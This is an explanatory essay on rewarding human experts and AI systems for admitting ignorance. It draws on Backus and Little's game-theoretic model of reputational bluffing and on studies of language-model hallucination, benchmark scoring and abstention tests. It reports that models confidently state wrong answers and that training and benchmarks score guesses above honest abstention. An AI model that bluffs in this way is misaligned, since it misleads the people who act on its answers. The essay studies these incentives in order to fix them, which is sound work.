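# Rewarding Advisers and AI Systems for Admitting Ignorance

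## Answering, guessing and saying "I don't know"

An adviser who does not know the answer to a question can abstain, which means replying "I don't know", or guess, which means answering as if he knew. The adviser may be a scientist, a consultant, an intelligence analyst or an AI system. The decision-maker, who asked the question, acts on the reply and later judges the adviser by it. Which reply the adviser gives depends a good deal on what each one earns him. Anyone who relies on advice therefore has to work out how to reward advisers so that those who know the answer give it and those who don't know admit it.

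Economists and political scientists have studied this problem mostly separately from computer scientists. They treat it as a matter of career concerns, since experts want to look competent and admitting ignorance can make them look incompetent. Computer scientists encountered it in language models, the AI systems that produce text, which sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, a fault known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), although his birthday is in autumn.

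### A regulator asks about a chemical

Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, build their theory of expert advice around the head of an environmental agency who must decide how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical. She does not know whether it harms people, so she asks a scientist. She then picks a level of regulation, *a*, from 0 (no limits, right if the chemical is harmless) to 1 (the strictest limits, right if it is harmful). The policy is worth 1 − (*a* − *ω*)², where *ω* is 1 for a harmful chemical and 0 for a harmless one. Because the error is squared, large mistakes reduce the value disproportionately more than small ones. A policy that is off by half loses a quarter of the value, and one that is completely wrong loses all of it.

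Suppose that before the adviser speaks there is a 60% chance that the chemical is harmful. If the regulator learns nothing more, her best choice is *a* = 0.6. She is then 0.4 away from the right policy with 60% probability and 0.6 away with 40% probability, so on average she gets 1 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.76. If an adviser who knows nothing tells her "harmful" and she believes him, she sets *a* = 1 and gets 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.60. She would have got 0.16 more on average if he had said "I don't know".

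The size of that gap depends on how unsure the regulator already was. If *p* is the prior chance of harm, and harm is the likelier case, believing a guess of "harmful" leaves her worse off by (1 − *p*)², which is 0.25 when the odds are even but only 0.01 when she was already 90% sure. The gap also depends on whether she has a sensible intermediate option. If she could only ban or permit the chemical, she would ban it at a 60% chance of harm anyway, and an admission would help her only by sparing her a guess of "safe". Backus and Little have in mind modest emission limits or warning labels, and many decisions allow similar half-measures. An admission can also prompt her to commission the missing research.

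So far we have assumed that the regulator believes what advisers tell her. If she knows that they sometimes guess, she will discount their advice, but she will also lose some of the value of informed advice because she cannot tell it from guesses. Suppose half of all advisers are competent and, independently, half of all such questions have an answer in the scientific literature. An adviser knows the answer only when both conditions hold, which is one case in four. Suppose also that every adviser who doesn't know says "harmful". The average value of the policy is then as follows.

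| What happens | Average value of the policy |
|---|---|
| The regulator asks nobody and acts on the 60% prior | 0.76 |
| Ignorant advisers guess "harmful" and she believes every reply | 0.70 |
| Ignorant advisers guess "harmful" and she discounts for it | 0.80 |
| Ignorant advisers say "I don't know" | 0.82 |

The credulous regulator does worse than if she had asked nobody. The wary one works out that a reply of "harmful" now means a two-in-three chance of harm, so she sets her limits at 0.67 instead of 1, even when the adviser has read the studies and is right. Five-sixths of her loss relative to the honest case comes from partly ignoring this good advice, and the rest comes from following bad advice. Backus and Little prove more generally that, in their model, the policy is worth strictly less in any equilibrium with guessing than when every adviser who doesn't know the answer says so.

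This matters because a guess usually sounds like knowledge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that in tests of language models, 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedges were also a weak sign of error, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Human experts hedge more freely, but their hedges are not always more informative. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1.

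### Two reasons for not knowing

The scientist in the example may not know whether the chemical is harmful because he isn't good enough at his job to find or digest the literature that settles the question. Or he may be competent, but the literature may contain no answer. Backus and Little treat competence as a property of the adviser and difficulty as a property of the question. In their basic model, the adviser learns the truth only if he is competent and the question is answerable. They connect this with an older distinction in the philosophy of probability between epistemic uncertainty (what we don't know but could) and aleatory uncertainty (what we cannot know, such as the next roll of a die).

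The two kinds of ignorant adviser are equally bad at saying whether the chemical is harmful, but they differ in what they know about the question. A competent scientist who searches the literature and finds no answer has learnt that there is none to find, whereas an incompetent one can't tell whether a better scientist would have found one. The regulator hears "I don't know" from both. She can't simply ask why, because if "nobody knows" damaged a reputation less than "I am not up to this", every incompetent adviser would say "nobody knows".

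AI systems show both sorts of ignorance. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The fault lay with the adviser, since the question is easy and a sister model, DeepSeek-R1, gets it right by spelling the word out. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point to questions that better models and web search cannot make answerable, including impossible questions and requests for birthdays that no source lists. Whether a question is answerable can also depend on the tools available. A date that no model could recall from its training may be easy to find with web search, so "answerable" has to mean answerable by a competent adviser with the same resources.

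### Fixed scores and reputations

A reward can be a fixed score that someone announces or builds into a marking program before the question arrives. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, abstaining might earn 0 and a wrong answer might lose *L* points. Alternatively, a wrong answer might earn 0 and abstaining might earn partial credit *t*. These numbers determine how sure an adviser must be for answering to score better on average than abstaining. If *L* or *t* is zero, as in an ordinary exam with no deduction for mistakes, a guess can only help. The score doesn't depend on what other advisers say.

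When the reward is reputation, no reply has a fixed value. In Backus and Little's model, a scientist's payoff is the regulator's belief that he is competent, plus some weight (possibly zero) on how well the policy turns out. She has to infer his competence from what he says, so the value of a reply depends on which kinds of adviser would give it. In the numbers above, half of all advisers are competent. If everyone without an answer admits it, two in three of those who say "I don't know" are incompetent and one in three is a competent adviser with an unanswerable question. The admission therefore lowers her estimate of his competence from one half to one third. If all the incompetent advisers bluffed and only the competent ones admitted ignorance, the admission would make her certain he was competent. Experts seem to expect that admitting ignorance will count against them. Issues in Science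 and Technology describes a realistic fear among them that decision-makers will reward "bravado or waffling over candor".

Human advisers can be paid a flat fee, paid for being right, or paid through a mixture of the two. Backus and Little mention a flat fee for an expert whom nobody is likely to consult again. This is close to giving every reply the same score, so it removes the reason to bluff, but it also removes a reason to find out the answer. Paying experts for being right gives them a reason to find out the answer but also a reason to bluff when they don't know it.

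Developers train AI systems against a fixed scoring scheme, most clearly in verifiable-reward training. The model attempts a question, usually several times, a program marks each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a typical scheme, which gives 1 for a solution the program judges correct and 0 otherwise, so an honest "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the method is attractive because nobody has to show the model how to reach an answer, as long as a program can recognise a right one. A lucky guess can therefore get the same mark as a sound derivation. Developers can change the scheme. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with one reward for a right answer, another for "I don't know" and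 nothing for a wrong answer.

Reputation matters again when people compare finished models. Each reply on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, still has a fixed score, but developers and customers treat the total as evidence of how capable the model is and choose between models on that basis. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 article that such scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, and eventually of the model that people get to use. Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Counting only right answers, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. A customer who saw only the accuracy figures would pick o4-mini, but might choose differently after seeing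 the errors as well.

### What the judge can find out afterwards

Both kinds of reward depend heavily on what is discovered after the reply. Backus and Little distinguish four situations, which look like this in the regulator's case.

| Check | What the regulator learns later | How she might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the reply itself | She never sees how a different policy would have turned out |
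| Answer check | Whether the chemical was harmful | A study already under way reports, or long-term health effects appear |
| Answerability check | Whether a competent adviser could have known | Other experts assess the quality of the evidence, or she examines it herself |
| Both | Whether it was harmful and whether that was knowable | A later review settles the harm and shows what the literature contained at the time |

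Backus and Little call the answer check "state validation" and the answerability check "difficulty validation". In their model, advisers who care almost only about reputation never admit ignorance under an answer check alone, but may do so under an answerability check. Real events often provide some of both checks. An election result shows whether a forecaster named the right winner, and if the margin was tiny and depended on accidents nobody could have foreseen, it also shows that the question was hard.

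AI systems are usually graded on whether their answers are correct. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks. Several were multiple-choice tests with an answer key. SWE-bench, a benchmark for software repairs, runs the repaired program through a set of tests. Four of the ten used another language model for at least some of the grading, which can let a confident wrong answer pass. For training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual look-ups and games as fields where a program can grade the answers. Developers still need human judgments for subjective questions, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). If a question is about the future, the grader has to wait for the event.

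Even a reliable checker may be able to confirm only one of the possible answers to a question. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a model that must judge whether a piece of code works. If the model reports that the code is faulty and names an input on which it fails, a program can confirm this by running that input, but no number of passed tests can prove that code is correct. "I don't know" is also hard to confirm, because an answer key doesn't show whether a model that abstained could have answered correctly. In their mathematics trial, Bottman and Oblomkov reward abstaining without checking this.

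Some advisers give a probability instead of answering or admitting ignorance, and a single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If an adviser puts the chance of harm at 70% and the chemical proves harmless, his estimate may still have been defensible. Over many replies, the regulator can check whether he is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things to which he gives a 70% chance happen. Issues in Science and Technology contrasts American rain forecasts, which are well calibrated, with the political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from foreign-policy experts over many years, which were generally overconfident. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice. If 60% of all chemicals that come before the regulator are harmful, an adviser who answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells her nothing she didn't already know.

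## Checking whether the answer was right

The most obvious way to discourage bluffing is to find out later who was right. An adviser who invents an answer will often get it wrong, and the decision-maker can remember this the next time she needs advice. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who collected forecasts from foreign-policy experts, has long argued for this kind of check. In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), he predicts that pundits will speak more carefully once they feel someone is measuring their accuracy.

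At present, he argues, they avoid clear mistakes by staying vague. A pundit might say that a tax rise "could" cause a recession, but people take "could" to mean anything from almost no chance to a 60 or 70% chance. Pundits who make definite predictions can still excuse their mistakes. Someone who predicted that Canada would break up, for example, can say that it is only a matter of time. When Tetlock compared political analysts' confidence with events, he found that those who claimed to be 80 or 90% sure were often right only 60 or 70% of the time.

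Checking forecasts against outcomes can also show which forecasters are skilled. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament with questions about matters such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their team won. Each year they moved the most accurate 2% of their forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". The superforecasters' results did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they would have if these people had merely been lucky. An article in Good Authority complains that we know more about the accuracy of one superforecaster, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska, than about the accuracy of Paul Krugman or Bret Stephens, whose newspaper columns reach millions.

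The winning team's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because tournaments damage the reputations of people who update their beliefs badly. They also suspect that opponents in a polarised debate would make more modest claims if they had to compete in a tournament. Both ideas are plausible, but the team's experiments didn't isolate the effect of scoring, because they varied training and teamwork while the organisers scored everybody. In *Superforecasting*, a summary of one of Tetlock's talks, Brand (2015) claims less cautiously that keeping score is "all it takes" to improve forecasting.

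Most advisers, such as consultants, answer only a few questions, mostly in words, and their clients form their own opinions of them. In the 2018 version of their paper, Backus and Little quote the economist Steven Levitt, who could count on one hand the times he had heard someone in a company say "I don't know" in front of the boss. Companies do eventually find out whether many of their predictions were right, so the prospect of a check does not seem to be enough to make people admit ignorance. Backus and Little's model offers an explanation.

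### Who knows what

The chemical is harmful with probability *p*, the expert is competent with probability *pg*, and the question is answerable with probability *pe*. Both sides know these probabilities, and the expert also knows whether he is competent. The table shows what he learns, and how often, in the running example, where *p* is 0.6 and *pg* and *pe* are both 0.5.

| Expert | Question | What he learns | How often |
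|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Answerable | The chemical is harmful | 15% |
| Competent | Answerable | The chemical is harmless | 10% |
| Competent | Unanswerable | Nobody could know | 25% |
| Incompetent | Either | Nothing | 50% |

After the expert replies and the regulator sets her policy, she learns the result of the check and forms an opinion of him. Backus and Little use *γ* for the weight he gives to the value of the policy, compared with a weight of 1 for his reputation, which is her belief that he is competent. They start with *γ* = 0, which means the expert cares only about his reputation.

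Their first proposition is that the policy is worth most when experts are honest. Its average value is then *pg* × *pe* + (1 − *pg* × *pe*)[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)], or 0.82 in the example. The proposition compares equilibria, situations in which each expert gives the reply that is best for him, given how the regulator will interpret it, and her interpretation fits how experts behave.

The second proposition concerns a regulator who can check nothing. The expert's reputation then depends only on what he says, so he can say whatever impresses her most, regardless of what he knows. In the model, the regulator therefore learns nothing from any reply and acts on her prior. Backus and Little admit that it is extreme to assume the expert cares only about his reputation, since a scientist will usually care at least a little whether a poisonous chemical is allowed into the air he breathes.

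### Why a wrong guess costs nothing extra

Suppose now that a study will eventually show whether the chemical is harmful. Suppose also that all experts are honest and that the regulator expects this. An admission then leaves an expert with a reputation of

*pg*(1 − *pe*) / [*pg*(1 − *pe*) + 1 − *pg*],

which in the example is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

If he says "harmful" instead, there is a 60% chance that the study proves him right. The regulator expects only informed experts to make such claims, and only competent experts are ever informed, so she becomes certain that he is competent and his reputation rises to 1. There is a 40% chance that the study proves him wrong. That shows her he had no answer, which he would also have revealed by admitting it. She can't infer that he is incompetent, because a competent expert with an unanswerable question is no better at guessing and has just as much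 to gain from it. Even then, his reputation is therefore at least 0.33, so his expected reputation from guessing is at least 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.73.

So an expert without an answer would guess rather than admit ignorance. The odds hardly matter, since even the less likely answer, "harmless", would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.60 on average. Disliking risk would not make experts more honest, because a wrong guess would leave them no worse off than admitting ignorance. If the regulator rehired only experts she thought were at least average, one who admitted ignorance would certainly lose his job, while one who bluffed would keep it six times in ten.

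Once the regulator expects bluffing, a right answer impresses her less, but experts still do better by guessing. In the equilibrium that Backus and Little derive, experts without an answer say "harmful" two-thirds of the time and "harmless" one-third. If they all said "harmful", a correct "harmless" would prove competence, so some would switch to it. In equilibrium, a correct "harmful" leaves the expert with a reputation of 0.56, a correct "harmless" with 0.67 and a wrong answer with 0.33. Either guess gives an average reputation of 0.47, well above the 0.33 for an admission. More generally, Backus and Little show in their third proposition that if experts care only about reputation and the regulator can check only the answer, no equilibrium of the kind studied in the paper contains any admissions of ignorance.

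Checking answers alone fails to produce honesty even without assuming that experts are either perfectly informed or useless. Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"*, show this in two versions of the model, one where incompetent experts sometimes find the answer and one where competence and difficulty vary continuously. In both, experts who lack an answer are equally likely to guess correctly, however competent they are.

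### What the check still improves

An answer check gets informed experts to say what they know, because they know the study will confirm it. If experts care only about their reputations, the check raises the average value of the policy in the example from 0.76 to about 0.78. If experts were honest, the average would be 0.82, so the check achieves roughly a quarter of the possible gain.

Even this overstates what the check does for policy. The supplement shows that if experts care very slightly about getting the policy right, informed experts may report what they know without any check, while the others guess "harmful" 60% of the time. This gives the regulator 0.775, almost exactly what she gets with the check. If she wants a follow-up study only to improve the advice, it is therefore about as useful to her as experts' slight concern for the policy.

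The check does more to help her judge the expert. In the no-check equilibrium just described, she thinks he has an even chance of being competent, whatever he replies. With the check, her estimate moves to somewhere between 0.33 and 0.67 after a single question. If experts always give the more likely answer when they are stuck, the competent ones in the example will be right 80% of the time and the incompetent ones 60%, so she could tell them apart after enough questions even if nobody admitted ignorance. This fits the tournament evidence, which is strongest on identifying good forecasters.

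Answer checks also make honesty easier for experts who care a lot about the policy. Admitting ignorance hurts the expert's reputation somewhat but leads to a better decision, and he will do it if *γ* is large enough. In the example, *γ* must be at least 4.2 with no check and at least 2.5 with an answer check, so even with the check he must care at least two and a half times as much about the value of the policy as about being thought competent. Below these thresholds, nobody in the model ever admits ignorance. Backus and Little find that the threshold is above two for most combinations of competence and difficulty, with or without an answer check. They doubt that many experts care this much, because a policy usually affects a specialist's own life far less than his professional standing does.

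### How badly can the regulator think of a wrong guesser?

The argument depends on what the regulator concludes from a wrong answer. Her opinion can't fall below 0.33 because Backus and Little impose a rule they call the Markov restriction, adapted from the theory of repeated games. If two experts expect the same payoff as each other from each possible reply, the rule requires them to choose their replies in the same way, and the regulator must assume that they do even when she hears something she didn't expect. A competent expert with an unanswerable question and an incompetent expert both think that the chance of harm is 60%, and both want to look competent, so any given reply is worth the same to both. If one would bluff, so would the other, and the regulator therefore can't tell from a failed bluff which of them she is dealing with.

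Some such rule makes sense because an expert has all kinds of private information, including what he ate for breakfast, and without a restriction a theorist can let the regulator infer almost anything from an unexpected reply. Backus and Little compare the regulator's opinion of a failed bluffer to a threat, which deters only if the person making it would carry it out. She can't just decide to believe that every failed bluffer is incompetent when she knows that competent experts have the same motive to bluff.

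Appendix A covers the case without the restriction. The regulator may then regard anyone who guesses wrong as certainly incompetent, so a guess of "harmful" is worth only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. Honesty is possible if admitting ignorance leaves the expert with a reputation at least as high as the chance that his best guess is right. In the running example an admission is worth 0.33, so honesty is still impossible. But suppose that 90% of experts are competent and only 20% of questions are answerable. Most people who say "I don't know" are then competent experts with unanswerable questions. An admission is worth 0.72/0.82, or 0.88, so experts would rather admit ignorance than guess.

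Checking answers can produce full honesty only if the share of competent experts exceeds the chance that the best guess is right, because admitting ignorance always makes an expert look somewhat worse than average. If only half of all experts are competent, answer checks can't produce full honesty, however harshly the regulator judges mistakes.

In the profession where 90% are competent, she can be much less harsh. Experts will stay honest as long as she gives a wrong guesser no more than about a 70% chance of being competent. She could justify this figure if she thought incompetent experts were a little over three times as likely to bluff as competent ones who had no answer. That seems possible, because competent scientists may have more scruples about bluffing or be more used to questions that nobody can answer.

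Backus and Little anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that even a slight difference between the payoffs of the two kinds of expert would technically lift the restriction, but they call this "a red herring". They think the rule should make theorists say exactly which difference between experts explains a difference in behaviour. That is a fair demand to make of theorists, but a regulator can't use it to learn whether the experts she deals with differ in this way. If they do, a wrong answer should lower her opinion of them more than an admission of ignorance would.

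Their other defence is that honesty without the restriction is fragile. Suppose each expert has some private reason, unrelated to his competence, to prefer one reply to another. If this leads even a few of them to bluff, the regulator can learn from actual failed bluffs. The share of competent experts among the bluffers will be the same as among everyone without an answer. In the profession where 90% are competent, a wrong guess would then leave an expert no worse off than an admission. A guess would be worth 0.95 and an admission 0.88, so everyone without an answer would start to bluff.

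This is a strong argument against some equilibria. Without the restriction, experts in the running example may admit ignorance even when the regulator can check nothing. In one such equilibrium, competent experts tell the truth, while incompetent ones say "I don't know" half the time, "harmful" 30% of the time and "harmless" 20%. Every reply leaves the expert with a reputation of exactly 0.5, so experts have no reason to prefer one reply to another, and even the slightest private preference breaks the equilibrium.

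The argument is less convincing against honesty when answers are checked, because the expert then strictly prefers to admit ignorance, by 0.88 to 0.60, and a slight preference for bluffing wouldn't change his mind. The argument works only if at least a few experts have strong reasons to bluff and these reasons are no more common among the incompetent. Both conditions could hold in practice, but neither follows from the model.

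Real audiences may also draw harsher conclusions than the regulator in the model. Tetlock imagines that Nate Silver, whose forecasts of the 2012 American election were accurate, had given Barack Obama an 80% chance two weeks before the vote and that Mitt Romney had won. He thinks Silver's credibility would have collapsed, although an 80% forecast allows for the other result one time in five. A public that reacts this way might well punish a failed bluff more than an admission of ignorance. But severe punishment for wrong answers can bias advice as well as discourage guessing. Tetlock says that politicians attack intelligence agencies virtually every time they make a mistake, and that an agency that has just raised a false alarm, as over weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, will go to great lengths to avoid another, even if this means underestimating the next threat.

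### Other ways in which reputation distorts advice

Economists had found well before 2020 that concern for reputation can distort advice. Backus and Little cite several papers, including one by Canice Prendergast from 1993, in which experts bias or overstate their reports to look competent. They also draw on work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen from 2006, in which the adviser has some private information and the decision-maker later observes the truth, as under an answer check. The adviser does not report his information truthfully, and may shift his report towards what the decision-maker already believes so that it is less likely to turn out wrong. Similarly, experts without an answer in Backus and Little's equilibrium say "harmful" 67% of the time, although the chance of harm is only 60%.

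These earlier models leave out the difficulty of the question. They treat the quality of an expert's information as depending only on the expert or on the information itself. If a question may be one that no expert can answer, a wrong answer is weak evidence of incompetence. Backus and Little therefore propose checking whether the question was answerable.

Checking answers can also lead experts to hide what they know. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) considers an expert who can recommend an action outright or attach a condition to it. A doctor might tell a patient to have a treatment, or to have it only if certain symptoms appear. The condition improves the advice only if the expert is competent, and he doesn't know whether he is. The patient later sees whether the choice was right. If the doctor gave no condition, she learns nothing about his competence, because in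 this model unconditional advice is right half the time whoever gives it.

Suppose half of all doctors are competent, and conditional advice leads to the right choice 90% of the time when it comes from a competent doctor and 50% of the time when it comes from an incompetent one. Conditional advice is then right 70% of the time overall. The patient's estimate of the probability that the doctor is competent rises from 0.50 to 0.64 if the advice is right and falls to 0.17 if it is wrong. On average the doctor's reputation stays the same, but the advice puts it at risk. If he loses more from a fall in reputation than he gains from an equal rise, he may prefer to leave the condition out and give worse advice.

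Davies considers an expert who keeps his job as long as he looks no worse than a replacement. With the numbers above, a doctor in this position is certain to keep his job if he gives unconditional advice, but has only a 70% chance if he gives conditional advice. He will therefore include the condition only if the job is worth no more than two-thirds as much to him as being right this time. The patient can make him candid again by promising to keep him whatever happens, or by making it clear that she will never consult him again. Either way, she can no longer use the answer check to decide whether to rehire him.

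Davies points out that his competent experts pretend to know less than they do, while Backus and Little's ignorant experts pretend to know more. Davies's expert can say less without changing his reputation, so a cautious one keeps quiet. For Backus and Little's expert, saying "I don't know" hurts his reputation as much as a wrong answer would, so he may as well guess. An organisation that starts checking its advisers' answers could find that the ignorant ones bluff while the competent ones give vague answers.

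Both models describe a single piece of advice, and advisers with long careers may behave differently. Davies notes that Klein and Mylovanov (2017) argue that the hedging in Ottaviani and Sørensen's work is limited to short time horizons. An expert who expects to be judged on a long record may stop trying to impress in the short run if he doubts he can keep doing so.

Backus and Little's negative result also applies only where the penalty for a mistake is whatever the decision-maker infers from it about the adviser. A fixed score penalises mistakes without any such inference. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and abstaining earns nothing, a guess with a 60% chance of success loses 0.2 points on average, whether or not competent advisers would have made the same guess. IARPA's tournament scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,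 so a confident mistake received a larger penalty than a hedged one, whatever anyone thought of the forecaster. The lack of overconfidence among Tetlock's forecasters is therefore compatible with Backus and Little's result, because these forecasters faced a stated penalty for error as well as a check on their answers.

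## Checking whether the question could be answered

Backus and Little propose checking afterwards whether the question could be answered. The check relies on the only advantage that a competent expert without an answer has over an incompetent one, which is knowing that there is no answer to find. If the regulator learns that the question was unanswerable, anyone who claimed to know the answer was bluffing, even if his claim later turns out to be right.

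Unlike checking the answer, checking whether the question could be answered gives the person doing it grounds to think worse of a bluffer than of someone who admits ignorance. A competent expert with an unanswerable question knows that she will expose a bluff, so he has nothing to gain by bluffing. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the check will show and may take the risk. So if she catches someone bluffing, she can reasonably conclude that he is incompetent.

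### When everyone admits ignorance

Suppose all experts are honest and the regulator expects this. An expert's reputation then depends on his reply and the result of the check.

| Reply | Question was answerable | Question was unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" or "harmless" | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | *pg* |

An expert who says "I don't know" to an answerable question must be incompetent, because a competent one would have found the answer. If the question was unanswerable, every honest expert would have said the same, so his reputation stays at *pg*, the share of experts who are competent.

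A competent expert without an answer knows that the question is unanswerable. He gets *pg* from admitting ignorance and nothing from bluffing, so he always admits it. An incompetent expert knows only that the question is answerable with probability *pe*. A bluff is therefore worth *pe* to him and an admission is worth (1 − *pe*)*pg*. He admits ignorance if

(1 − *pe*)*pg* ≥ *pe*, or equivalently *pe* ≤ *pg*/(1 + *pg*).

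This is the condition for full honesty in Backus and Little's fourth proposition, which assumes that experts care about their reputations and, very slightly, about the policy.

If half of all experts are competent, the limit on the share of answerable questions is one third. If 30% of questions are answerable, an incompetent expert gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from admitting ignorance and 0.30 from bluffing, so everyone is honest. If only the answer were checked, nobody in the same position would admit ignorance.

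Now suppose that half of all questions are answerable, as in the running example. If the regulator expected honesty, an incompetent expert would get 0.50 from bluffing and only 0.25 from admitting ignorance, so some of these experts start to bluff. As more of them do so, bluffing pays less, because a confident answer to an answerable question no longer proves competence. Admitting ignorance pays more, because fewer incompetent experts are doing it. The two become equally attractive when the share of incompetent experts who admit ignorance is

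[1 − *pe*(1 + *pg*)] / (1 − *pg*),

which here is 0.25/0.5, or one half. The other half bluff, saying "harmful" 30% of the time and "harmless" 20%. In this equilibrium a confident answer to an answerable question leaves an expert with a reputation of 0.67, and so does an admission on an unanswerable one. An incompetent expert has an even chance of each, so either reply is worth 0.33 to him. A competent expert who admits ignorance is certain to get 0.67, which is more than the 0.50 he started with.

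The policy's average value is then 0.79, so the check achieves half of the possible gain, compared with about a quarter for an answer check.

Full honesty still requires that most questions be unanswerable, because *pg*/(1 + *pg*) would be just under one half even if nearly all experts were competent. Backus and Little think this describes research conferences and academic journals, where good experts often don't know the answer and feel comfortable saying so, which lets bad experts say so too. In an organisation where qualified people mostly handle routine problems, an incompetent expert has too much to lose by admitting ignorance. Once *pe* exceeds 1/(1 + *pg*), or two-thirds in the example, only competent experts ever admit ignorance.

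### Why experts must care a little about the policy

An answerability check does not reveal to the regulator whether the chemical is harmful. An expert who knows it is harmful would therefore earn the same reputation from any given reply as one who knows it is harmless. If both care only about reputation, Backus and Little's Markov restriction requires them to behave the same way. Backus and Little show in their supplement that the regulator may then learn whether the question is answerable, but never what the answer is. So she sets her limits at 0.6 whatever the expert says.

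This problem goes away if the expert cares even slightly about the policy, because an expert who knows the answer then prefers the reply that leads to the better policy.

Another solution is for the regulator to check the answer too. A bluffer then succeeds only if the question is answerable and his guess is right, so bluffing "harmful" is worth only *pe* × *p*. Full honesty is possible if *pe* is at most *pg*/(*pg* + *p*). In the running example, this raises the limit on *pe* from 33% to 45%.

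Experts who care more about the policy will be honest over an even wider range. When half of all questions are answerable, experts are fully honest under an answerability check only if they give the policy a weight (*γ*) of at least 1.6. The minimum weight is 2.5 under an answer check and 4.2 with no check.

### Why more answerable questions can lead to worse decisions

Backus and Little's sixth proposition shows that a regulator doesn't always make better decisions when science can answer more of her questions. The table gives the results of their formulas for the running example, with half of all experts competent and a 60% chance of harm.

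| Share of questions that are answerable | Incompetent experts who admit ignorance | Average value of the policy | Value if everyone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| 33% | All | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 50% | Half | 0.790 | 0.820 |
| 67% | None | 0.792 | 0.840 |
| 90% | None | 0.811 | 0.868 |

When between one third and one half of questions are answerable, raising that share gives competent experts more to report, but it also makes bluffing safer for incompetent ones. The extra bluffs make every confident answer less believable, and this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge. Once all the incompetent experts are bluffing, raising the share further no longer does this harm, but the regulator doesn't get back to 0.80 until about 77% of questions are answerable.

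The drop is small, about a hundredth of the best possible policy value, and I doubt a regulator would notice it. The gap between the last two columns matters more. It grows from zero to almost 0.06, so dishonesty hurts her most in fields where the answers are usually known.

Hiring a higher share of competent experts always improves decisions in this equilibrium, but it can also increase admissions of ignorance. If 40% of questions are answerable and the share of competent experts rises from 50% to 60%, admissions rise from 70% to 72% of replies. When more experts are competent, an admission damages an expert's reputation less, so the remaining incompetent experts are more willing to make one.

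### How to check answerability

Backus and Little suggest several practical methods, including peer review, in which other experts judge whether a colleague's approach could have answered the question, without trying to answer it themselves. They can do this long before anyone knows the truth about the chemical. But reviewers from the same field may share its mistaken beliefs about what its methods can show. If they wrongly think a question is answerable, they will mistake a competent expert's honest admission of ignorance for incompetence.

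The regulator can also ask a second expert. If he finds a convincing answer, the question was answerable, but she learns much less if he finds nothing, because he may be incompetent too. In the running example, an honest "I don't know" from a second expert raises the chance that the question was unanswerable from 50% to only 67%.

Backus and Little propose paying some experts for being right and others a flat fee, and asking some only whether the evidence is solid. A second expert who worries about his reputation could still bluff about the quality of the evidence. The supplement describes an equilibrium in which experts say only whether the question is answerable. With the numbers above, the incompetent ones guess at random, saying "answerable" half the time.

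Third, the regulator, or whoever evaluates her advisers, could learn enough about research methods to judge the evidence directly. She could then check whether it comes from randomised trials, whether anyone has replicated it and whether the subjects were people or animals. This should help her spot a confident claim that rests on a few anecdotes. It would help less in judging an expert who says "I don't know", because she would need to know that he hadn't missed a better study.

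Finally, a decision-maker can plant questions she believes are unanswerable and see who claims to know the answer. She then doesn't need to check anything later, but the method fails if advisers can recognise the planted questions and are honest only about those. She may also be wrong about which questions are unanswerable. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of language models, uses questions based on web pages that appeared after a certain date. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ended before any of those pages existed, still scored 19.8% accuracy on the supposedly unanswerable questions without looking anything up. A decision-maker who treated every answer to these questions as a bluff would have punished some correct answers.

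Backus and Little did not test their proposal on human experts. They support it with the model and with examples such as peer review, which cannot show how often real experts would respond to an answerability check as the theory predicts. Tests of AI systems provide some evidence on a related point, because test designers can write thousands of unanswerable questions.

### How AI models handle unanswerable questions

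*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Some contain a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made three of the sets by deleting the information before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

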